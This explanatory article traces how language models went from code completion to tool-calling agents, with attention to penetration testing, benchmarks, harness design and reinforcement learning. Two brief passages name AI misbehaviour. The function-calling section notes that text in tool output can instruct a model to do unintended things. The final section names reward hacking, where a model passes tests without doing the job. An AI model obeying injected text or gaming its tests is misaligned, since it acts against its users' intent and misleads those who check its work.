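# Agentic language models in offensive security: from code completion to tool-calling loops

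## Code completion, chat assistants and what security testers do

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems on behalf of their owners, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Testers began using large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, in about 2023. At first the models mostly answered testers' questions. Increasingly, a model works as an agent, which means it runs in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the results and continues towards a goal. An agent can start a security tool, read its text output and pick the next step without a person in between. Much of this ability came from software development, where models began by completing lines of code for programmers.

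### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Ordinary software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A few hundred repetitions produce a paragraph or a Python function. The probability of a whole text is the product P(first token) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two), and so on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in existing text.

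A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Text outside the window has no influence on the next token. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, put the typical window at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in 2023 and 64,000 to 128,000 in 2024, when one of Google's models accepted up to a million.

Code completion needs almost nothing beyond a model that continues text. The editor sends the model the code around the programmer's cursor and shows the model's continuation as a suggestion. If the programmer has just typed a comment describing a function, the most likely continuation is often the function itself.

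### Codex, HumanEval and Copilot

Codex made this practical. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI took GPT models trained on general text and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub repositories. The largest version had 12 billion parameters. The existing token vocabulary handled code's frequent indentation badly, so OpenAI added tokens for runs of spaces, which cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30 percent.

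To measure the result, the team wrote a test called HumanEval. Each of its 164 problems gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short English description of what the function should do, and the model writes the body. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then run the function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published exercises, and a model trained on GitHub might reproduce them. They ran the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution because programs that gave wrong results often scored higher on textual similarity than programs that worked.

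Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general model of the time, solved none. Codex solved 70.2 percent when it had 100 attempts at each problem and only one had to pass.

Both figures use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible draws of k attempts that contain no correct one, and the score is the average over all problems. Repeated attempts help much more on some problems than on others. Three sample problems in the paper have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With a hundred independent attempts, success is practically certain on the first two, but the chance on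 the third is only about 39 percent.

The paper presents repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers try things and fix bugs. The approximation is rough because a programmer uses the error message from one attempt to write the next, whereas Codex started every attempt from the same prompt. The researchers ran the generated programs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that they built to guard against damage from untrusted code, but they did not feed any results back into the model.

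A variant of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the researchers used the unit tests to choose an attempt, but 44.5 percent when they chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Most of the gain from the extra attempts therefore depended on a check outside the model of whether a program worked.

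Codex did poorly on problems with many steps. On artificial problems that chained simple operations, such as converting text to lower case, each added operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. Models improved quickly at writing short functions. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) lists freely downloadable models that scored between about 68 and 80 percent on HumanEval with a single attempt per problem.

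Most programmers first encountered Codex through GitHub Copilot, an editor extension that suggested whole lines or entire functions as they typed. GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of it on 29 June 2021. According to GitHub's product page at the end of 2022, *Your AI pair programmer*, users accepted 26 percent of the suggestions on average. Copilot did not test the code it suggested, and its context was so small that it could miss a useful function elsewhere in the same file. GitHub also advised developers to make sure that their editor did not run generated code before they had reviewed it, which is nearly the opposite of how coding agents now work. Inline completion is still available alongside these agents. GitHub's documentation describes suggestions that predict where the next edit belongs as well as what it should be, and the user can still accept them, dismiss them or keep typing.

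### Chat, with a person in the middle

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Human trainers first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, whose scores guided further training of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT still worked by predicting the next token, and it produced a reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far. The chat format helped programmers considerably because they could describe a problem in plain words, ask for an explanation and follow up, since the earlier exchange stayed in the context window.

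Users still had to run the code themselves. In one of the sample conversations in OpenAI's announcement, a user pastes in a fragment of code that does not behave as expected. ChatGPT's replies include requests for more context and, eventually, for details of what happens when the code runs. They also include a guess that the program never closes a certain communication channel, and a line of code to fix it. The guess was wrong, because the fragment already contained an instruction to close that channel when the function ends. The suggested line also misspelled the channel's name, so it would not have compiled. Trying to run the code would have revealed the misspelling, but only the user could do that and paste the error back into the chat.

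This is single-turn assistance, in which each request gets one answer and the person does all the work between answers. That work adds up because debugging takes many rounds. *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) analysed 28 hours of video broadcast by 11 professional developers as they worked on open-source projects. On average, the developers edited and ran their program seven times before they fixed a defect, and each cycle took about a minute. These figures varied widely, and developers who broadcast their work may not be typical. Still, programmers will recognise the pattern of forming a hypothesis about the cause, changing something, running the program and finding that the hypothesis was wrong.

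### The vocabulary of offensive security

Security testers look for vulnerabilities. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, including weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. An exploit is a program or script that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability.

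"Zero-day" is a looser term. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires that the vulnerability be previously unknown. Red Hat, a software company, notes that some people use the word for a flaw that nobody has patched and others for a flaw that nobody has made public. Happe and Cito's 2025 paper defines a zero-day as a vulnerability unknown to the vendor, so no fix exists, and a one-day as a known vulnerability whose available fix the system's owner has not yet applied. The difference matters in judging what an AI system has done, because somebody has already found and described a one-day, and that description may have been in the system's training data.

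A penetration test is a security test in which the testers imitate real attacks. Unlike a break-in, it has the owner's authorisation, which should be given in writing and in advance. Radack's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) points out that even a covert test, hidden from the organisation's own IT staff, has the full permission of upper management. The permission has a scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the test may include. The full guide that Radack summarises, which NIST published in 2008, recommends that the plan name both the systems that testers may test and those they may not, such as a critical payroll database, and that it state prohibited activities unambiguously. If another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing too.

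NIST divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, the parties agree on goals and rules, and no testing takes place. In discovery, the testers gather information about the target and work out where it may be vulnerable. In the attack phase, they try to confirm the suspected vulnerabilities by exploiting them. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends with an account of the weaknesses, their seriousness and possible remedies. A successful attack often yields only a little more access or information, which the testers take back to discovery and start again.

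*Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) reports interviews with twelve professional security testers, mostly from Central Europe. A penetration test usually occupies one or two people for five to ten days. Red-teaming takes three or four people and more than thirty days. The team covertly pursues a specific objective, such as access to one server, and also tests whether the defenders notice.

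Many testers learn and practise on capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which they recover a hidden string, the flag, from a practice system. The interviewees said that skills carried over in both directions between these exercises and paid work. They also described the tasks as narrow because each is built around one vulnerability, and specialists in industrial equipment found them shallow. Capture-the-flag tasks later became a common way to test language models, so these criticisms are relevant to those tests too.

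Nearly all of this is dual use: the same knowledge and tools serve defenders and intruders. An exploit that proves to a system's owner that a flaw is real works just as well for an intruder. In 2021, Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but they expected this to change with more powerful models.

### Running, reading and guessing again

The testers Happe and Cito interviewed describe a process much like debugging. They work out how a system should behave, send it a request, and investigate any difference between the response and what they expected. They use the output of one tool to adjust the next run of another. Most of them distrust all-in-one products and prefer many small programs that each do one thing well, even though they must then merge the results by hand. A good part of the job is therefore reading one program's output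 and deciding what to run next, which a language model can at least attempt.

In a part of their 2025 paper that they call speculation, Happe and Cito argue that penetration testing suits language models unusually well. Corporate networks resemble one another. For example, over 90 percent of the thousand largest companies manage user accounts with the same Microsoft product. The same mistakes therefore recur, and testers have published many step-by-step accounts of finding them, which end up in training data. Plausible but false model output also does less harm here than elsewhere, because a wrong guess about a target resembles the hypotheses that human testers try and discard. The argument rests partly on the experience of one of the two researchers, a penetration tester for 13 years, because few studies of how testers work exist.

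The parallel with programming has limits. A developer with a good set of tests can see whether a fix worked, but a tester who gets an error message often can't tell from it whether they have found a vulnerability, a working filter or a harmless bug. A failed attack may also lock an account or crash a server that people are using, whereas a developer can undo an edit. Several of the professionals interviewed in 2023 doubted that automation would get far, and more than one said that a "fully automated tool cannot replace a pen-tester".

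Copilot and the first version of ChatGPT could not have tested this, because neither could start a program and receive its output. Doing so required tool calls, which are structured text that a model generates to have the surrounding software run something.

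## How a tool-calling loop works

A language model only produces tokens, even when it makes a tool call. An ordinary program around the model reads the call, decides whether to carry it out and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Engineers call this program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The model and the harness repeat this cycle until something stops them.

### One cycle

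*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. (OpenAI has reused the name of its 2021 model for a family of agents.) The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of each tool, a few facts about the machine such as the current folder, and the user's request. Each tool description gives the tool's name, a sentence about what it does and a list of its inputs. One tool is a shell, the program that accepts typed commands and starts other programs. Its description lists one required input, the command, and optional ones such as the working folder and a time limit.

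The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a few lines of JSON, a text format for labelled values, containing the tool's name, its inputs and an identifier. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, and the model's first call is a command to display that file. The harness runs the command and adds both the call and its output to the history under the same identifier, so that the model can match them up. It then sends the whole history to the model again.

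In pseudocode, without the details that vary between products, the loop looks like this:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + goal

while budget remains and no person has interrupted:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop (the model has declared itself finished)

    if the call is valid and permitted:
        result = run(call)
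    else:
        result = error message
    add result to history

    if a verifier confirms the goal:
        stop (goal reached)

stop (budget used up, or a person stepped in)
```

Only the line `reply = model(history)` involves the language model; the rest is conventional code. Before running a call, the harness checks that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form, and often that the user has allowed the action. If a check fails, the model receives an error message and can correct the call in the next cycle.

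The model retains nothing between cycles, so Codex resends the whole history every time. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of cycles. If each cycle adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains about 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about five million. Prompt caching removes most of the extra computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged part of the prompt. It works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so Codex adds to the end of the history and avoids editing what is already there. For example, if the user changes the agent's permissions during a session, the harness appends a new message about them. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to stop the cache from working.

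### From ReAct to function calling

The loop's best-known predecessor is ReAct, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two lines of work that researchers had mostly pursued separately, one on models that wrote out their reasoning before answering a question and one on models that picked actions in an environment such as a text-based game. A ReAct model alternates between the two. It writes a thought, then an action, and the surrounding program inserts the action's result as an observation.

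At step t, the model has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_(t−1), o_t), which contains the observations and actions so far, and it chooses its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L is called a thought. It does not change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so influences what the model does next.

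Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training and gave it between one and six worked examples of the pattern. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in the article, or finish with an answer. On questions that draw on several articles, ReAct got 27.4 percent right, compared with 25.7 percent for a version that acted without writing thoughts and 29.4 percent for one that reasoned without looking anything up. ReAct did best of the three at checking factual claims, with 60.9 percent. The gains were larger in tasks that consist mainly of actions. In a text game about finding and moving household objects, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 percent of games and the best prompt without thoughts in 45 percent. In a simulated online shop, the success rates were 40 and 30 percent.

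The researchers also read 200 of the question-answering runs to see why they had succeeded or failed. Invented facts accounted for 56 percent of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none of the sampled ReAct failures. Nearly a quarter of the ReAct failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, and almost half were reasoning errors, which included runs where the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

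*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and reports that even substituting synonyms in the examples affected performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that alternating thoughts with actions improves planning. It is a weaker objection to the loop itself, because the observations still give the model information it did not have. The findings also suggest that a handful of examples in a prompt is a fragile way to teach a model to use tools.

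AI companies soon began to train models for tool calling. On 13 June 2023, in *Function calling and other API updates*, OpenAI announced versions of its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models with extra training to recognise when a request needs a function and to reply with JSON that fits the function's description. Given a weather function and a question about the weather in Boston, the model returns the function's name with "Boston" as the location. The developer's program runs the function and passes back the result. On his blog that day, the software developer Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI's announcement already warned that text in a tool's output can instruct the model to do things nobody intended, and advised developers to ask users for confirmation before actions with real-world effects.

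### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling standardised how a model requests a tool but not how a harness connects to one. Developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and service, such as an assistant and a company's document store, so ten applications and twenty services could need 200 connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard meant to replace these separate connectors. Each application and service needs to support only the protocol, which reduces the 200 connectors to 30 implementations.

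*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes the host, the client and the server. The host acts as the harness, building the prompt, sending it to the model and interpreting the reply. If the reply contains a call to an MCP tool, the host passes the call to a client, which converts it into an MCP message and sends it to a server. The server operates the tool, such as a database, and returns the result along the same path. The model has no direct connection to the server and receives only the tool's description and the text returned.

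The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers were then downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. In the new version, every request carries all the information the server needs, so different copies of a server can answer successive calls. If a tool needs to keep information between calls, the maintainers recommend that it return a label, which the model includes in its next call. They found that this worked better than hiding the information in the connection, because the label appears in the model's history and the model can pass it from one tool to another.

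Tool descriptions take up space in the context window. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with 80 tools, whose descriptions take about 700 tokens each and use some 55,000 tokens before the agent has done anything. As a remedy, the paper describes giving the model only two small tools, which together take about 170 tokens. The model can use them to look up the other tools, whose full descriptions are loaded when it asks for them.

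### Why one shell can replace many tools

An agent with one tool for reading files and another for searching them can do only those two things. A shell takes a single line of text as input, but through it the agent can start any program on the machine that its account may run and feed one program's output into another. If no suitable program exists, the agent can write one, save it and run it. Language models handle text, and shell commands and their output are text. Malik and colleagues point out that training data contain millions of examples from manuals, forums and public code. A model therefore already knows the common shell commands, whereas it has to learn an unfamiliar MCP tool from its description during the run.

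A harness can therefore be very small. Researchers from Princeton and Stanford designed special editing and searching tools for SWE-agent, a coding agent they released in 2024. A year later they concluded that better models no longer needed much of this tooling. Their replacement, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines of Python at its core and a shell as its only tool, according to its *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. It still scored over 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of 500 software repairs. Gulati (2025) observes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that it does not depend on function calling either. The harness picks the command out of the model's reply, much as in ReAct.

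*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 office tasks, such as ordering equipment or updating records, on three business platforms. The first had only a shell and a file system, the second had the tools of a ready-made MCP server, and the third clicked through web pages. Across four models, the shell agent completed 73 to 79 percent of the tasks and the MCP agent completed 33 to 39 percent. The web agent did about as well as the shell agent overall, but generally cost several times as much.

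The shell helped mainly because it did not limit the agent to operations somebody had thought of beforehand. The MCP agent completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks on a platform where it had 83 narrow tools, and more than half on one where it had 7 general ones. Giving an agent one generic tool that could send any request to the platform closed nearly the whole gap. A shell is the most readily available tool of this kind. Bechard and colleagues work for ServiceNow, which makes one of the three platforms. They tested MCP servers as they found them, so a better-designed server might have done much better.

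Security testers already work mostly by running small programs and reading their output, so a shell suits them too. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight representative systems from 2024 and 2025, seven of which use a shell as their tool. A shell's generality also makes it hard to restrict. Malik and colleagues describe shell access as all-or-nothing, whereas an MCP server can let a model read database records but not delete them. A program's output format can also change between versions, and the model has to work out from plain text whether a command succeeded.

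### How a run ends

The model usually ends the run itself. In ReAct, it chose the "finish" action. In Codex, a reply without a tool call returns control to the user, though such a reply may also be a question to the user. Ending the run this way relies on the model's judgement, which may be wrong.

A verifier, a check outside the model such as a set of unit tests, is a more reliable basis for ending the run than the model's statement that it has finished. In a capture-the-flag task, the harness can compare the string the agent submits with the real flag and stop as soon as they match. Many jobs have no such check, so the harness has to rely on the model's statement.

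The harness also limits cycles, tokens, time or money, because an agent that goes wrong may otherwise continue indefinitely. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for questions that draw on several articles and five for checking claims. More steps did not help; only about one percent of the runs with correct answers had used all the steps allowed. When a run reached the limit, they had the model answer from memory 21 times and took the most common answer. This raised the score on the multi-article questions from 27.4 to 35.1 percent, although voting alone scored 33.4 percent. By comparison, Bolin mentions that one request to Codex, a present-day agent, can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

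Finally, a person can interrupt the run or refuse permission for an action. Sometimes the run only needs input from the person and then continues. The 2026 version of MCP has a standard procedure for this. The server returns a request for input, such as a confirmation or a missing detail, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

### Repairing a failing test

Suppose a website shows ten products per page, and a short Python function called `page_count` calculates the number of pages. One of the function's three unit tests fails, and a developer asks an agent with a shell to fix the function. The table shows the new text the model receives in each cycle and the model's reply.

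| Cycle | New text in the model's context | The model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instructions, the description of the shell tool and the developer's request | A call to run the tests |
| 2 | One test of three fails: for 101 products the function gives 10 pages, and the test expects 11 | A call to display the function |
| 3 | The function's only line: `return items // per_page` | A call to add 1 to the result and run the tests again |
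| 4 | Two tests fail: 100 products now give 11 pages when the test expects 10, and 0 products give 1 page when it expects 0 | A call to change the line to `return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page` and run the tests again |
| 5 | All three tests pass | A message that explains the repair, without a tool call |

The original line divides the number of products by the number per page and rounds down, so it loses the last, partly filled page. The model's first repair fixes the failing test but breaks the two that had passed. A chat assistant would probably have offered the same line, and the developer would have found the new errors later. Here the model receives the test output in cycle 4, and the two wrong answers show that the function should add a page only when there is a remainder. The second repair does this by adding nine to the number of products before dividing by ten and rounding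 down.

By cycle 5, the model's context contains everything in the rows above, including its own mistaken repair. The model had no such record in the repeated sampling that Chen and colleagues used in 2021. Passing the three tests does not prove the function correct for every input, and the agent has no information about requirements missing from both the tests and the request.

### How errors add up

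Feedback matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and each attempt at a step succeeds 95 percent of the time regardless of what happened before. Without retries, the chance of completing the task is 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. If the agent notices every failure and retries the step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Although the model is no better at any single attempt, the chance of completing the task rises to 0.9975^32, or about 92 percent.

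Reliability per step also determines how long a task can be before the chance of success drops below one half. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step succeeds with probability p and errors are not corrected, the success rate falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, that is 14 steps at 95 percent reliability per step and 277 steps at 99.75 percent. Small improvements in reliability per step can therefore greatly extend the length of task that an agent can manage.

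The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. The retry figure also assumes that the agent notices every failure, can restart the step from scratch, and is as likely to succeed on the second attempt as on the first. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the 92 percent drops to 43 percent. If it notices them all but a retry works only half the time, the figure drops to 44 percent. Programming with good tests comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but security testing often doesn't, because error messages are ambiguous and accounts get locked.

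Errors in real runs are also not independent, because a model's own mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived one at a time. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first word, but by the fifteenth even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then rewrote the history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, though accuracy had dropped somewhat even when the history had none. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. The task differed from most agents' work because nothing told the model when a total was wrong.

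When the environment does report errors, agents often recover. Bechard and colleagues found that failed commands and rejected requests were about as common in successful runs as in unsuccessful ones. In one run, an agent ordering a tablet computer formatted its request incorrectly and then sent it to addresses that did not exist, but it worked around both problems and placed the order. Most of the failed runs had stopped making progress, sometimes repeating the same steps until they reached the turn limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that a later model was far more likely than a 2023 GPT-4 model to adapt to its mistakes instead of repeating the failed action. Agents in that study still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

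Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a retry helps less than the calculation implies. When METR had agents attempt the same tasks several times, an agent's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites these figures. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, because the cause is often the task itself rather than bad luck.

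Such differences make it harder to infer the failure rate per step from overall results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. The success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, and tasks on which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time would be about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. METR measured a larger gap, with the 50 percent tasks four to six times as long as the 80 percent tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

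Zhao shows that the data cannot establish whether the risk of failure changes during a run. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure at every step and the other half a 20 percent risk. At the first step, the average risk is 10.5 percent. By the eleventh step, most runs on the hard tasks have ended, and the average among the remaining runs is about 3 percent, although the risk has not changed in any task. In Zhao's model, a gap of more than a factor of four is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or even rises.

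Zhao also directly tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists of material in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The tasks were artificial, but penetration testing also appears to get harder as tasks get longer, in a way that single-step reliability does not measure. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing agents. Better tools would have resolved 68 percent of the failures on web exercises that took one to three steps, but 79 percent would have remained on a practice network that required five to ten linked steps. Agents forgot login details they had found earlier, committed too soon to one line of attack, or kept gathering information without using it.

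## How coding assistants became agents

With Copilot in 2021, a programmer read a suggested line and accepted or dismissed it. With ChatGPT, the programmer pasted an answer into a file, ran the code and pasted any error back. Agents in editors and terminals took over the pasting and running, but the programmer still had to approve each edit or command. As of late 2026, many programmers describe a job, leave the agent to do it and review the finished change. In April 2026, AI generated about three quarters of the new code at Google, and human engineers reviewed it.

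The loop alone does not explain this change. ReAct had already demonstrated the loop in 2022, and the first popular attempt to use one for whole tasks mostly failed.

### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT on GitHub at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The user gave the program a role and a few goals in plain English, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. Auto-GPT then prompted GPT-4 for a plan, a critique of the plan and a command, ran the command and added the result to the next prompt. The commands included searching the web, reading and writing files, and running Python code. By default the user approved each command, but a "continuous mode" removed that step. The project collected more than 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, within weeks.

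Codex uses essentially the same loop today, but users found that Auto-GPT often repeated searches or kept dividing a goal into smaller goals without finishing any. The GPT-4 version that most developers could use had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so earlier steps soon dropped out of the prompt. Auto-GPT could look up fragments of them in a separate store, but did not always retrieve the right ones. GPT-4 also had no special training for calling tools until OpenAI added it that June. And a goal like "grow my business" has no verifier, so nothing in the environment showed whether a step had helped.

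Failed runs were also expensive. At GPT-4's launch price of three cents per thousand input tokens, a step that filled the context window cost about 25 cents, and a run of 50 such steps cost about $12 whether or not it achieved anything. It is hard to tell which weakness mattered most, because the evidence is mainly users' accounts rather than experiments. In software development, tests could serve as the missing verifier, and most serious projects have them.

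### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

Jimenez and colleagues (2023) turned those tests into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, with 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers had resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own change.

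SWE-bench grades the change with two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, so they detect damage to features that already worked. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. A HumanEval problem required one short function, whereas a SWE-bench problem may require coordinated changes in several files. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a count in which two projects, Django and SymPy, supply 1,236 of the problems, more than half.

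The best model in the 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its change in a single reply without running anything, rather than working as an agent. Even when given exactly the files that the developers had changed, Claude 2 solved only 4.8 percent, so finding the right files was a small part of the difficulty.

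Agents did better within months. In March 2024 Cognition announced Devin, which it called an AI software engineer, and reported that Devin had solved 13.9 percent of a 570-problem sample of the benchmark. In *SWE-agent*, Yang and colleagues (2024) solved 12.5 percent of the full benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo and published their harness. They argued that a model needs an interface designed for it, much as human programmers rely on good editors. Their agent could view a file 100 lines at a time, search the project and replace a range of lines. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the harness rejected it and returned the error message.

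The researchers then ran an ablation. They changed one part of the interface at a time, kept the model fixed, and ran each version on the same 300 problems.

| Interface given to GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No special search command | 15.7% |
| Edits accepted without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| Whole history kept, instead of only the last five tool outputs in full | 15.0% |
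| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |

Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search command, because the agent tended to page through every result until it used up its budget. Showing the agent the whole file or the whole history also hurt its performance. Three percentage points is only nine problems, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance, but the difference between 11 and 18 percent is harder to attribute to chance.

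*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats interfaces of this kind as transitional and proposes redesigning software itself for machines to use. Coding agents, at least, have so far moved back toward interfaces built for people. The SWE-agent team later returned to an ordinary shell because newer models could manage with one.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex CLI that April. Both run in a terminal on the developer's computer, where they can read the project, edit files and run commands. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs a command that might have side effects, and the user can approve whole categories of action in advance. Codex CLI also let the user choose how much to approve by hand.

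In May 2025 OpenAI added a cloud version of Codex that leaves the developer's review until the agent has finished. Each task runs in a separate environment loaded with the user's code, usually for 1 to 30 minutes. The developer then receives a proposed change, the commands the agent ran and the test results. At first these environments had no general internet access, for security reasons, but OpenAI later made it an option. By March 2026 more than two million people were using Codex each week.

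Reviewing a finished change is less tedious than approving every command, but it lets the agent build on a mistaken idea that a developer approving each step could have stopped early. The reviewer also has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning from the code and a log.

Agents in late 2026 work for much longer. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story from July, Cognition's head of research describes Claude Fable 5 as the first model he would trust to run overnight. The article also says that when Cognition built Devin in early 2024, the basic mechanics of an agent barely worked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that it produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Both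 pages are advertising. The proof is the best evidence in them because a program checks every step, so a polished but wrong answer would fail.

These agents also divide work among models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an early user who compared the model to an incident commander because it sent faster models to gather information and coordinated them. Alternatively, a cheaper model can do the job and consult the expensive one when it gets stuck.

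### Learning from tasks with automatic checks

Training on existing text gives a model only indirect practice at multi-step work. A forum answer usually contains the command that solved the problem but leaves out the ones tried before it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and the training algorithm updates it based on the outcomes.

A model's developers might train it on a repository with a bug and a set of hidden tests. They run the agent several times from the same starting point, and the runs differ because each token is sampled at random. In one run the agent might read the error message first, while in another it edits the wrong file. At the end of each run, a program executes the tests and assigns a reward, for example 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens the model produced in the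 better runs become more probable and those in the worse runs less probable. The history of each run also includes tool output, but the algorithm doesn't train the model to produce it.

In symbols, suppose that G runs earn rewards r_1, …, r_G. Each run i gets an advantage, A_i = r_i − mean(r), which measures how much better it did than the average. The basic update moves the parameters θ in the direction

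Σ_i A_i Σ_t ∇_θ log P_θ(token t of run i | everything before it)

where the inner sum covers only tokens that the model generated. If two runs out of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each successful run has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed run one of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches the model nothing. Developers therefore need many tasks that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a widely used version of this method in 2024, which also rescales the advantages and limits how far the model can move in one update.

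Every token in a run receives the same advantage, so a useless command in a successful run becomes slightly more likely. Over thousands of runs, however, helpful habits such as rerunning the tests after an edit turn up more often in successes than in failures, and the accidental credit tends to cancel out. Nobody has to label the correct next step, which would be impractical for a run with hundreds of tool calls. But such a run may yield only a single pass or fail, which makes the training expensive. A model may also learn to pass the tests without doing the job, a problem known as reward hacking.

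The method depends more on having an easy, reliable way to check results than on the task being software development. Mathematics problems with known answers and capture-the-flag tasks can both be checked this way.

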